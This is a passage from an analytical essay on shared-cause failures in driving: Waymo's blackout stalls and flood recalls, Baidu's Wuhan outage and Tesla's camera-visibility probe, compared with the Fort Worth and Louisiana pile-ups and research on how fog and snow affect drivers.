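Over those eleven hours the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. One car could have made several of these stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mistakes stops for cars in its summary of a city hearing, where it puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since a car may also stand for two minutes in a traffic jam. This is surely true, but Waymo keeps its regular stoppage figures confidential, so nobody outside the company can subtract an ordinary Saturday's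 stops from the total.

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following days, that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the crossings involved one. The fleet could handle most junctions well and still jam the streets, because a single stopped car can block a lane.

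In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. The city counted at least 63 of these retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. But these figures don't distinguish short stops from long ones, and at the hearing Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The hearing was held on 2 March 2026 before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency crews had to move themselves. Both accounts can be true, because a car can delay a crew without the crew having to move it.

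City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. They made 31 calls to its hotline for emergency crews, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had slowed the hotline too. The city therefore had no quick way to get a particular car removed when it most needed one.

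Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles. Lurie asked the company to take the cars off the road immediately and said that it complied. In its filing, Waymo presents the suspension as its own response to conditions on the streets and does not mention the call. We don't know when Lurie called, so we can't tell whether Waymo would have suspended the service at 5:55 PM anyway.

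### How a queue overflows

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote agents it has for each car, so any calculation has to use invented numbers. Suppose 50 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request. Together they clear 100 requests a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 50 a minute and reaches 1,000 after 20 minutes. A car that joins the queue then will wait ten minutes for the agents to clear the requests ahead of it.

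| Requests per minute | Backlog after 20 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | almost none | seconds |
| 110 | 200 | 2 minutes |
| 150 | 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| 200 | 2,000 | 20 minutes |

At just under 100 requests a minute, the agents answer almost at once and the service looks healthy, but with slightly more requests, a backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts. This fits Waymo's remark that its confirmation requests had worked well during smaller outages, which would have given Waymo little warning of what a larger one could do.

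When requests arrive in such a queue at 150 a minute, every minute before the operator acts adds half a minute to the wait. If requests then fall to 80 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need 50 minutes to clear it.

Ordinary days are a poor guide to how many agents are needed when hundreds of cars meet dark traffic signals in the same hour, because those cars' requests for help are not independent. If cars needed help independently and sent an average of 50 requests a minute, the standard deviation would be only about 7, and a minute with more than 100 requests would come less than once in a thousand years. The same 50 agents would then look like more than enough.

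A real backlog eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 needs help once in every 20 minutes of driving, and the agents can handle 100 requests a minute. While all the cars are moving, they send 150 requests a minute, so a queue forms. As more cars stop to wait, requests fall, and the backlog settles when about 1,000 cars, a third of the fleet, are stopped in the road and the other 2,000 send 100 requests a minute.

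In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An agent might then answer one car's request while that car remained stuck behind another whose request was further down the queue. If that happened, a cascade among the cars would have added to the common-mode failure. Smith has also observed that companies across the industry have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

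### Slow answers or lost contact?

Others suspected at first that the cars had lost contact with the agents. Axios reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and experts on self-driving cars thought the network outage might have cut the cars off. Smith, writing before Waymo published its explanation, listed lost communications as one possibility. Another was that the agents could reach the cars but the software rejected their recommendations. The cause matters because adding agents can shorten a queue but can't help a car with no signal.

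An overloaded team seems the better explanation for most of the stops. Waymo gives this explanation itself, even though it reflects poorly on the company. Dispatchers' calls also went through and then sat on hold, which suggests a shortage of people to answer rather than a failed connection. But a call from a dispatch centre is weak evidence about mobile reception at a dark junction several miles away, and Waymo's filing does not mention mobile networks. The late start of the trouble doesn't rule out a network failure either, because mobile masts with backup batteries can keep working for hours before they fail. Some cars may have been waiting for an agent while others had no connection to one.

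The blackout was a common cause of several problems. It darkened the traffic signals, cut the power at Waymo's facilities, and may have weakened the network the cars depended on for help. An operator that had planned for each problem separately could still have been unprepared for all of them on the same afternoon.

There is also disagreement about whether the condition was rare. Waymo called it a novel challenge, while Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. They were describing different conditions. Single dark traffic lights are common, and Waymo's software had a rule for them. But it was unusual for hundreds of driverless cars to meet dark lights across a third of a city, and the rule relied on a support team that could not cope with that many cars at once.

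Waymo more or less concedes this in its blog post. It introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and after the blackout it said it was "refining them to match our current scale". The precaution suited a small fleet but became a shared weakness as the company added cars, although no one had made a mistake in the software. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars send fewer of them.

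Smith's more basic objection is to what a car does while it waits. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a reasonably safe state without human help, whereas a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith thinks a Waymo car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. For years he has pushed for the standard to include a minimum requirement for that safe state. A stricter definition would have pressed Waymo to find a better fallback than standing still, though it would not by itself have cleared any junctions.

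### Floods

On Christmas Day, five days after the blackout, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. During the blackout, cars had stopped where they could have driven on. Floods the following spring exposed the opposite weakness in the software when, on 20 April 2026, a car in San Antonio, Texas, failed to stop.

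The empty car was on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, AccuWeather reported in *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

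The sensors had therefore worked, but the software responded wrongly to what they detected, so extra cameras or laser scanners would not have helped. The mistakes that Knight and Leveson's student programmers shared were also errors of reasoning.

Waymo decided on 24 April to recall the software and filed the recall on 30 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated on the regulator's form that 100% of them had the defect. The percentage can be much lower in a recall over badly made parts, because only some of the parts came from a bad batch. Here every car ran the same software and so had the same defect, but only one had gone into a creek, because few had encountered deep, fast-moving water on a high-speed road.

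On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they may drive. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Because it owns all the cars, it could apply these limits to the entire fleet that same day. An advantage of monoculture is that a correction reaches every unit as easily as a fault does. But the form describes no change to what a car does when it comes to deep water, and such limits work only if someone has foreseen the flood.

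The limits soon proved insufficient. On 20 May, a month after they came into force, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta. One Waymo car stalled in water near headlight height. Another drove through flooded roads several times and then stranded its passenger, the newspaper reporter Rachael Knudsen. The recall concerned faster roads, so these streets may have fallen outside the new limits, or the water may have risen before the weather controls took effect. It is unclear from Waymo's statements at the time which explanation is correct.

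Waymo paused its service that month in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin because of the incidents and forecasts of more rain. It also stopped driving on highways while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

Cars could also be too cautious. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that in early May a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while witnesses saw human drivers in the next lane get through without difficulty. The same problem appeared on a larger scale in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when 2.31 inches of rain fell on the city centre in a day, compared with an average of 2.6 inches for the whole of November.

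According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Waymo had followed the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road. By the mayor's count, at least five still got stuck on flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one that temporarily blocked a flooded junction near the Panhandle park and another disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. At a third location, a passenger waited half an hour before Waymo's staff got her car into the right-hand lane remotely. The company paused the service at about 11 AM and restored it the next day.

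Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) says the repeated trouble suggests that the problem is more complicated than it appears. One reason may be that the software needs a threshold for telling a puddle from a flood. If Waymo sets it too high, cars drive into deep water, and if too low, they block streets that other drivers can use. One setting can control thousands of cars, so an error in either direction affects all of them. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether it changed this setting between April and November, so the shift from driving into water to stopping may be a coincidence.

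Waymo does not appear to have released a final remedy by late November. Its recall form from May describes one as still in development, and Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentions only the tighter weather limits and the software safeguards that Waymo said it was working on. The company instead relied on taking cars off the road. With storms and exceptionally high tides forecast for Thanksgiving week, it withdrew its service from the whole Bay Area at 4 AM on Monday 23 November. It gave no return date but promised to resume gradually as the weather improved. Lurie said that the city and the company had discussed the forecast for several days. This was better coordination than during an earlier blackout, when they had resorted to an emergency telephone call.

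Withdrawing the cars prevents a common-mode failure by keeping them away from the hazard, but the weakness remains. It also makes every car unavailable at once, sometimes for a flood that never arrives. This is tolerable in a city where most people have other ways to travel, and Lurie was in any case asking residents to avoid unnecessary journeys. It would be more serious if a city depended on driverless cars, for instance to evacuate people before a storm. Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor, have called for emergency plans that account for such dependence.

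By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had imposed its own restriction, barring Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 17 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the reasons included an incident in which three of the cars entered an active construction zone and another in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were setting up a roadblock. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions, but it took its cars off freeways in every state. Three cars making the same mistake at the same site is a small-scale common-mode failure. As with the A320 grounding, the response affected far more vehicles than the failure had.

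### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many driverless cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in Wuhan, a city in central China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 PM about the cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said that 100 or more cars were affected. The police reported no injuries and attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). No storm or blackout that could explain it has come to light. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in the cars.

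As in San Francisco, people had trouble getting help. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), one passenger pressed the emergency button several times but was cut off each time, and he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. The report describes the fault as a failure of the cloud system, the central computers that exchange data with the cars.

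A commentary on the same portal, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives the most specific explanation. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal-risk strategy" that made each car stop where it was, in some cases on the city's ring roads. Several drivers then ran into the back of stationary cars. The commentary gives no source for the technical details, and Baidu had not publicly explained the cause when journalists asked in April. The police's phrase is still the closest thing to an official explanation. A lost connection is plausible, though, because it would stop many cars on different roads at about the same time, whereas a hazard on any one street would not.

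If the commentary is right, the two stoppages had different triggers but a similar weakness. In San Francisco, people answered the cars too slowly, and in Wuhan, the cars lost contact with the company's computers. In both cities, many cars then stopped in live traffic. Stopping is often safest for a single faulty car, and an engineer who tested one car at a time would probably approve of it, but it is much less safe when a hundred cars stop together on main roads at night.

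Chinese regulators seem to have drawn a similar lesson. The commentary describes a draft, completed on 16 June, of a mandatory national standard that would require a car with an unstable connection or no remote assistance to respond sensibly using its onboard systems. This is close to the requirement Smith wants for American cars, though its effect will depend on what regulators accept as a sensible response.

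Pony.ai and WeRide, Baidu's main Chinese rivals, both described their services as normal, as we would expect if the fault was confined to Baidu's systems. But the outage still had consequences for them. In April, Bloomberg reported in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, carried by The Straits Times, that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. No company could add cars to its fleet, start a new trial or expand to another city. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not immediately verify the story.

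The freeze lasted about three months. On 23 July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that permits were in force again. By 3 August, people could again book an Apollo Go car in three districts of Wuhan, about four months after Baidu suspended the service there.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla has a possible shared weakness in far more vehicles than Waymo or Baidu, although it has not led to a mass failure. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, relies on cameras alone. FSD steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over, so it is not driverless. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and at the time added software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

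NHTSA began investigating that software in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it gathers evidence for a possible recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is reviewing six more incidents. In the crashes NHTSA has examined, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before impact.

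Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to the company's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes there may have been other crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify all those in which FSD was on.

The driver is the backup in this design, but an inattentive driver depends on the warning. NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions, or that they needed to act. Fog can hide the road from the cameras and the driver at the same time, so both can fail together, as the speed probes on Air France 447 did. If the software also fails to recognise the fog, the driver may not be looking at the road when the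 cameras stop being useful.

In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how far the system can see in fog, smoke and glare, and why in 2024 Tesla changed a warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of cameras. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the letter does not describe the document's argument. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and NHTSA had not yet ordered a recall over the problem.

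The crashes on NHTSA's list are separate incidents. Drivers meet low sun or dust at different times and places, so a weakness shared by millions of cars has so far appeared in one crash at a time. A dust storm or fog across a busy motorway could affect many of these cars within minutes. The danger would depend partly on how many were using FSD. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of active subscriptions and the miles driven each month with the system on.

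## How do human drivers fail together in bad weather?

An icy bridge or a bank of fog can cause more than a hundred drivers to crash in one morning, even though they share no software and differ widely in age, skill and caution. The drivers all meet the same hard conditions at the same time, and most of them slow down too little. The first cars to crash then block the road for those behind. A large pile-up is therefore part common-mode failure and part cascade, and separating the two requires a detailed record.

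### The Fort Worth pile-up

Before dawn on 11 February 2021, 130 vehicles crashed on a 1,100-foot stretch of Interstate 35 West in Fort Worth, Texas. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Multivehicle Crash in Icy Conditions on Interstate 35 West* (2023). Six people died, four inside their vehicles and two on the road, where vehicles struck them after they had got out. Another 36 people went to hospital, according to an earlier NTSB news release (2023).

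The crash happened in two southbound toll lanes on an elevated part of the road, between unbroken concrete barriers. Elevated roads freeze quickly because cold air surrounds them, and the temperature had been below freezing for about 36 hours. NTEMP S3, the private company that maintained the road, had sprayed the lanes with brine about 44 hours before the crash. The NTSB considered this reasonable, but brine only delays freezing, so crews must keep checking for ice and spread salt where they find it.

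Light freezing rain fell between 1:34 and 2:10 AM, followed by mist and fog. The company NTEMP S3 had 15 technicians out in nine vehicles. They looked for moisture, pressed their brakes to feel for a skid, and sometimes used handheld thermometers. At 4:40 AM a crew found moisture two miles south of the site and salted the road there. The crew drove back north past the site at about 5:15 and noticed nothing. A supervisor said that staff had also spot-checked the southbound toll lanes and found them dry. Black ice is hard to see because the road surface shows through it. Some technicians, though not those who drove past the site, said that nobody had trained them to check for it. All the drivers depended on this one company to find the ice, much as Waymo's cars in San Francisco depended on one team to answer their requests.

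From 3:40 AM, seven electronic signs on and near the route displayed the warning "Icy conditions exist/please use caution". The nearest was 2.3 miles before the site. But the signs did not show a recommended speed, and the posted limit was still 75 mph. Texas law requires drivers to slow down in bad weather but does not specify by how much.

At about 6:04 AM a vehicle slid into the right-hand barrier, and others began to slide, spin and hit the barriers too. At about 6:13 an articulated truck ran into some of the disabled vehicles and came to rest across the lanes. After that, arriving vehicles slid into the growing queue.

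A camera on another truck recorded its approach to the stopped traffic. In the minute before the crash, the truck never exceeded 66 mph, 9 mph below the limit, and nobody overtook it. The stopped traffic came into view at 6:23:51. The truck began to slide 12 seconds later, when the display showed 47 mph, and hit the queue three seconds after that. The displayed speed lagged by about three seconds, so the truck was probably going somewhat slower than that when the slide began.

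The NTSB named the ice as the probable cause. It listed the company's failure to monitor and treat the road as a contributing factor, and found that drivers going too fast for the conditions made the outcome more severe. Police cited none of the drivers for speeding or driving too fast for the conditions.

### Why the drivers could not stop

Highway engineers calculate how far a car travels before it stops by adding the distance it covers while the driver reacts to the distance it covers while braking:

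d = 1.47Vt + V² / [30(f − G)]

Here d is in feet, V is the speed in miles per hour, t is the reaction time in seconds, f is the friction between tyres and road, and G is the downhill slope. The usual design values are 2.5 seconds for t and about 0.35 for f, which assumes controlled braking much gentler than an emergency stop. At 75 mph on the 3% slope at Fort Worth, the car travels 276 feet while the driver reacts and 590 feet while braking. The total, 866 feet, is the stopping distance the NTSB quotes from the national design standard. Drivers coming over the hill crest before the site could see about 950 feet ahead, so the road met the standard with about 84 feet to spare.

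The NTSB does not give a friction value for the ice. Suppose it was 0.1, a common assumption for icy roads.

| Speed | Distance needed at design friction | Distance needed on ice (f = 0.1) | Distance visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 mph | 866 ft | 2,950 ft | 950 ft |
| 66 mph | 700 ft | 2,320 ft | 950 ft |
| 47 mph | 400 ft | 1,220 ft | 950 ft |
| 40 mph | 310 ft | 910 ft | 950 ft |

A driver travelling at the speed limit who braked as soon as the queue came into view would still have hit it at about 65 mph. The highest speed from which a car could stop in time was about 41 mph, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumed coefficient of friction. The safe speed is about 52 mph if the coefficient was 0.15 and 23 mph if it was 0.05. Drivers could not measure the friction. The truck driver, who had either slowed to 66 mph or never gone faster, was still far above all three safe speeds.

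On an ordinary road, a vehicle at 66 mph needs about 12 seconds to stop under the same design assumptions. The truck driver had 15 seconds between the first view of stopped traffic and the collision, so the truck could have stopped in time if the road had not been icy.

### Shared error and cascade

The vehicles that hit the barriers between 6:04 and 6:13 mostly crashed independently of one another. They were on the same ice, and presumably travelling at a speed that would have been safe without it. Once the truck had blocked both lanes, even a driver who kept control could crash, because there was no gap in the barriers to steer through.

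Neither the ice nor the queue alone would have damaged 130 vehicles. On a dry road, most drivers could have stopped within the 950 feet they could see. If the bridge had been icy but empty, many would probably have got across. Traffic must have been crossing it in the hour before 6:04, although the ice may have grown worse by then. A few drivers had crashed on the ice before the queue formed. After that, nearly everyone who arrived crashed because the queue left them no clear road ahead.

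The southbound toll lanes carried about 20,200 vehicles a day, an average of 14 a minute. At that rate, 130 vehicles arrive in just over nine minutes, though traffic at six in the morning may have been lighter or heavier than average. An operator would have had to close the road within a few minutes of the first crashes to prevent most of the later ones.

The road's earlier safety record gave little hint of this, just as a fleet of cars that all break down on the same day can look safe for years beforehand. The NTSB counted 43 crashes, only one of them fatal, along about five miles of the southbound toll lanes around the site in the two and a half years from July 2018.

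### Fog and smoke in Louisiana

On 23 October 2023, dense fog mixed with smoke from a swamp fire near Lake Pontchartrain, according to *Super Fog causes multi-vehicle accidents along Interstate 55 in Louisiana* (2023), an account of the satellite images by CIMSS, a University of Wisconsin institute. At least 168 vehicles crashed on Interstate 55, in both directions, and 63 people were injured, according to Louisiana State Police's *Driver Arrested for Negligent Homicide After Deadly I-55 Crash* (2024).

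Police first reported eight deaths. Fires had burned at the scene, and investigators thought some bone fragments came from an eighth victim. Louisiana State Police's *I-55 Multi-Vehicle Crash Update* (2023) lowered the number to seven after forensic examination, though older notices still list eight.

The Louisiana crashes had many starting points. Weather & Radar's *Deadly "superfog" causes pileups near New Orleans Monday morning* (2023), a preliminary report from the same day, mentions at least 25 separate crashes and visibility that fell below 10 feet at times. Separate crashes in both directions cannot all be part of one chain of collisions, so the fog must have led many drivers to crash independently. Each crash could then grow as more cars ran into it.

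In FOX Weather's *Louisiana super fog death toll lowered after extensive investigation into fiery pileup* (2023), Erica Glory, a passenger who survived, says that she and her mother could see some way ahead and were keeping their distance from other cars. On the elevated part of the road, they suddenly could no longer see the front of their own car. They avoided the vehicles ahead, then sat and waited, afraid that someone would hit them from behind.

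Police found that James Fleming, a 60-year-old driver from Missouri, had stopped without hitting the crashed vehicles in front of him, but they blocked his way off the road. A truck weighing about 80,000 pounds, which had been travelling at around 60 mph just before the crash, then struck his car and killed him. In March 2024, police arrested the truck's driver on charges that included negligent homicide.

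In a cascade, a careful driver's safety depends on every driver behind. If 50 drivers approach a blocked road and each has a 98% chance of stopping, the chance that all 50 stop is only 36%. The Louisiana police treated the truck driver's speed as one person's negligence, whereas the NTSB treated excessive speed at Fort Worth as a general problem that better signs and limits could reduce. Both views can be right, because one driver going much too fast is enough to start a pile-up, but it grows quickly when most drivers are going somewhat too fast.

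### Does fog distort the sense of speed?

Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) suggested in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops* that fog distorts drivers' visual sense of speed, so they believe they are going more slowly than they are and speed up. If this is why people drive too fast in fog, nearly every driver has the same weakness.

The Independent's *Fog fools drivers into going faster* (1998) describes two experiments. In one, people watched simulated views from a moving vehicle, and the landscape seemed to move more slowly in mist and fog than in clear weather. In the other, people tried to drive a simulated vehicle at set speeds along a winding road, and they went faster as the view changed from clear to misty to foggy.

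The weakness of this work was its artificial fog. In *Motion Perception*, a commentary on the later research, Culham explains that such studies reduced contrast equally at every distance, as a fogged-up windscreen would. In real fog, a driver looks through more water droplets to see a distant object than a near one, so the road just ahead remains fairly clear while the horizon disappears.

Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) compared the two kinds of fog directly in *Foggy perception slows us down*. They used a driving simulator whose screen filled almost the whole field of view, and made the overall loss of contrast the same for both kinds. In the first experiment, 12 experienced drivers saw pairs of moving scenes, one clear and the other either clear or obscured, and judged which moved faster. In the second, ten other drivers learned to hold speeds of 40, 60 and 90 km/h in clear conditions,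 then tried to reproduce them without a speedometer. The table gives averages over the three speeds.

| View | Speed that looked the same as the clear reference scene | Speed people drove |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Realistic fog, moderate | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Realistic fog, severe | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Uniform haze, moderate | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Uniform haze, severe | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

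Realistic fog made speed seem higher, and people drove more slowly. When the fog was severe, a scene moving at about 42 km/h looked as fast as a clear scene at about 65 km/h. Uniform haze had the opposite effect, as Snowden and his colleagues had found.

To find the reason, Pretto and colleagues invented an "anti-fog" that hid nearby objects more than distant ones. Ten more drivers tried to hold 60 km/h and averaged 68 km/h in clear conditions, 53 in fog and 104 in anti-fog. Pretto and colleagues favour the explanation that fog hides the centre of a driver's view but leaves the edges clearer, and that people judge their speed to be higher when they rely on the edges. Culham finds this plausible but notes that the difference between near and far objects, or between the lower and upper parts of the view, might matter instead.

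Pretto and colleagues have the stronger case on the illusion itself, because they reproduced the earlier result and then reversed it by making the fog more realistic. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* (2021) also cites several later studies with results that agree with theirs. But they tested only very dense fog, with visibility of 30 and 10 metres, on a straight road with bare verges. Comments published with *Foggy perception slows us down* questioned how well such sparse scenes represent real driving. Pretto and colleagues replied that they had left out trees and signs to prevent people from judging speed by counting them.

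The illusion is also too small to keep drivers safe. Using the design values for reaction and braking, a driver who can see 30 metres ahead on a level road must go no faster than about 29 km/h to stop in that distance. In fog of that density, Pretto's drivers averaged 77 km/h, only 9% slower than in clear conditions. They were not being reckless, because they were trying to match a target speed rather than choose a safe one. But a 9% bias in either direction matters little when drivers need to slow down by about two-thirds.

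Drivers slow down in real fog but still go too fast, and it is unclear why. The Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* reports that average motorway speeds drop by 10 to 12% in low visibility. On a fog-prone road in Virginia, a study cited by the NTSB found that average speeds fell somewhat but were still too high for drivers to stop within the distance they could see. Drivers may misjudge distance. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* lists overestimated distance, along with misjudged speed, as a likely cause of risky driving in fog, and notes that people also follow the car ahead more closely. Drivers may also slow down deliberately without a good idea of how much is enough.

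### How much riskier is bad weather?

Pile-ups account for a small part of the harm. The Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?* lists about 745,000 crashes a year in bad weather in the United States between 2019 and 2023, or 12% of all crashes. They killed about 3,800 people a year, 9% of all road deaths. An older version of the page gives 22% of crashes for 2005 to 2014. The drop overstates any improvement in safety because the older figure included crashes on slick pavement, while the newer one counts only crashes that happened during bad weather. It excludes, for example, a car that skids on black ice under a clear sky.

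| Conditions | Share of weather-related crashes | Share of weather-related deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rain or mist | 77% | 74% |
| Snow, sleet, hail or freezing rain | 18% | 11% |
| Fog, smoke, dust or blowing snow | 4% | 13% |
| Severe crosswinds | 1% | 2% |

Crashes in low visibility are rare but about three times as deadly as the average weather-related crash, while crashes in snow and ice are less deadly than average. *Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* also links fog and drifting snow with a higher risk of death. A likely reason is that drivers who cannot see an obstacle hit it before braking.

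These shares do not measure how much bad weather raises the risk of a crash. About 10% of American crashes happen in rain, but rain raises the risk per mile only if people do less than 10% of their driving in it, and the agency does not publish that figure alongside its crash counts. If rain accounted for 5% of driving, the risk per mile would be roughly twice as high in rain as in other conditions. Culham cites a doubling of accident risk in fog.

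Estimates of how much snow increases crashes vary widely. In *Effects of winter precipitation on automobile collisions, injuries, and fatalities in the United States*, Black and Mote (2015) compared periods of snow, sleet or freezing rain in 13 cities with matched dry periods, and found 19% more crashes and 13% more injuries. The Ontario study cites research on American interstates in which snowstorms brought 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres, about 14 times the 0.41 in clear weather. The two results are hard to compare because the interstate study counted crashes per kilometre driven during snowstorms, when many people stay at home, while Black and Mote counted all crashes in a city during any winter precipitation, including light snow.

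### What drivers learn from snow

*Effects of snowfalls on motor vehicle collisions, injuries, and fatalities* (Eisenberg and Warner, 2005) is the most informative national study. Eisenberg and Warner matched 1.4 million fatal crashes in the 48 contiguous states from 1975 to 2000 to daily weather records. For 17 states in the 1990s, they also had data on 13.5 million crashes with non-fatal injuries and 22.9 million with only property damage. Snow days had 7% fewer fatal crashes than dry days, but 23% more non-fatal injury crashes and 45% more crashes with only property damage.

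Human errors are not independent, even those that cause only minor crashes. Suppose a state has 1,000 damage-only crashes on a typical dry day. If crashes were independent and the daily risk never changed, the count would have a standard deviation of about 32. A 45% increase on a snow day would bring the count to 1,450, which is 14 standard deviations above the average. Most of these crashes are separate and on different roads, though, so they add work for tow trucks and hospitals but don't necessarily close a city.

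In HealthDay's *First Snowfall Most Perilous for Drivers*, Daniel Eisenberg attributes the fewer deaths to people driving much more slowly in snow, which makes crashes less harmful. He also assumes that fewer people drive, although the study did not measure traffic. The Federal Highway Administration reports that traffic on main city streets can fall by 15 to 30% in bad weather. If snow reduced all traffic by that much, the risk per mile of a fatal crash would be 9% to 33% higher than on a dry day, and the risk of a damage-only crash 71% to 107% higher. Fewer fatal crashes therefore do not mean that a given journey is safer in snow.

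Crash severity is better evidence that drivers adapt than the number of crashes, because it does not depend on how many people are on the road. The ratio of fatal crashes to damage-only crashes was about 36% lower on snow days than on dry days, which fits Eisenberg's view that drivers slow down. Slowing down makes crashes less deadly, but drivers don't slow down enough to prevent them.

This adaptation seems to fade between winters. Eisenberg and Warner found 14% more fatal crashes on the first snow day of the year than on other snow days, and 34% more for elderly drivers. Multiplying the ratios gives a rough estimate of 6% more fatal crashes on the first snow day than on a dry day. Eisenberg thinks people may need a couple of snowfalls to change their habits. If so, drivers across a region are all out of practice on the same day, a shared weakness that disappears with practice. The increase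 could also arise because some people have not yet fitted winter tyres, or because the most nervous drivers stop driving in snow only after the first fall.

Drivers on a snowy street can see the hazard and have time to respond. At Fort Worth, however, the ice was nearly invisible and the road had been safe shortly before. In Louisiana, the fog thickened within seconds. Tobin (2022) notes evidence that changes in the weather in the hours before a crash may matter at least as much as the weather at the time. Experience of winter driving is of limited use to drivers who do not yet know that conditions have changed.

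According to federal figures cited by the NTSB, speeding was a factor for 42% of drivers in fatal crashes on icy roads, compared with 19% in dry conditions. The true difference may be smaller, because speeding here includes driving below the limit but too fast for the weather, and an officer who finds a wrecked car on ice may easily conclude that it was going too fast.

The NTSB's recommendations after the Fort Worth crash address both the shared error and the cascade. The NTSB asked Texas to install weather sensors at priority sites such as bridges, to offer its winter training courses to toll-road companies, and to allow speed limits that change with the weather. These would give all drivers the same speed limit for the conditions instead of leaving each to guess a safe speed. The NTSB also repeated earlier calls for speed cameras and for cars that can warn one another by radio. A sliding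 car could then alert drivers too far back to see it, and the system would help even if only some vehicles had the equipment. Texas had tested variable limits, and the trial sites had fewer crashes in bad weather, but the legal authority for the trial expired in 2015, and the state banned speed cameras in 2019.

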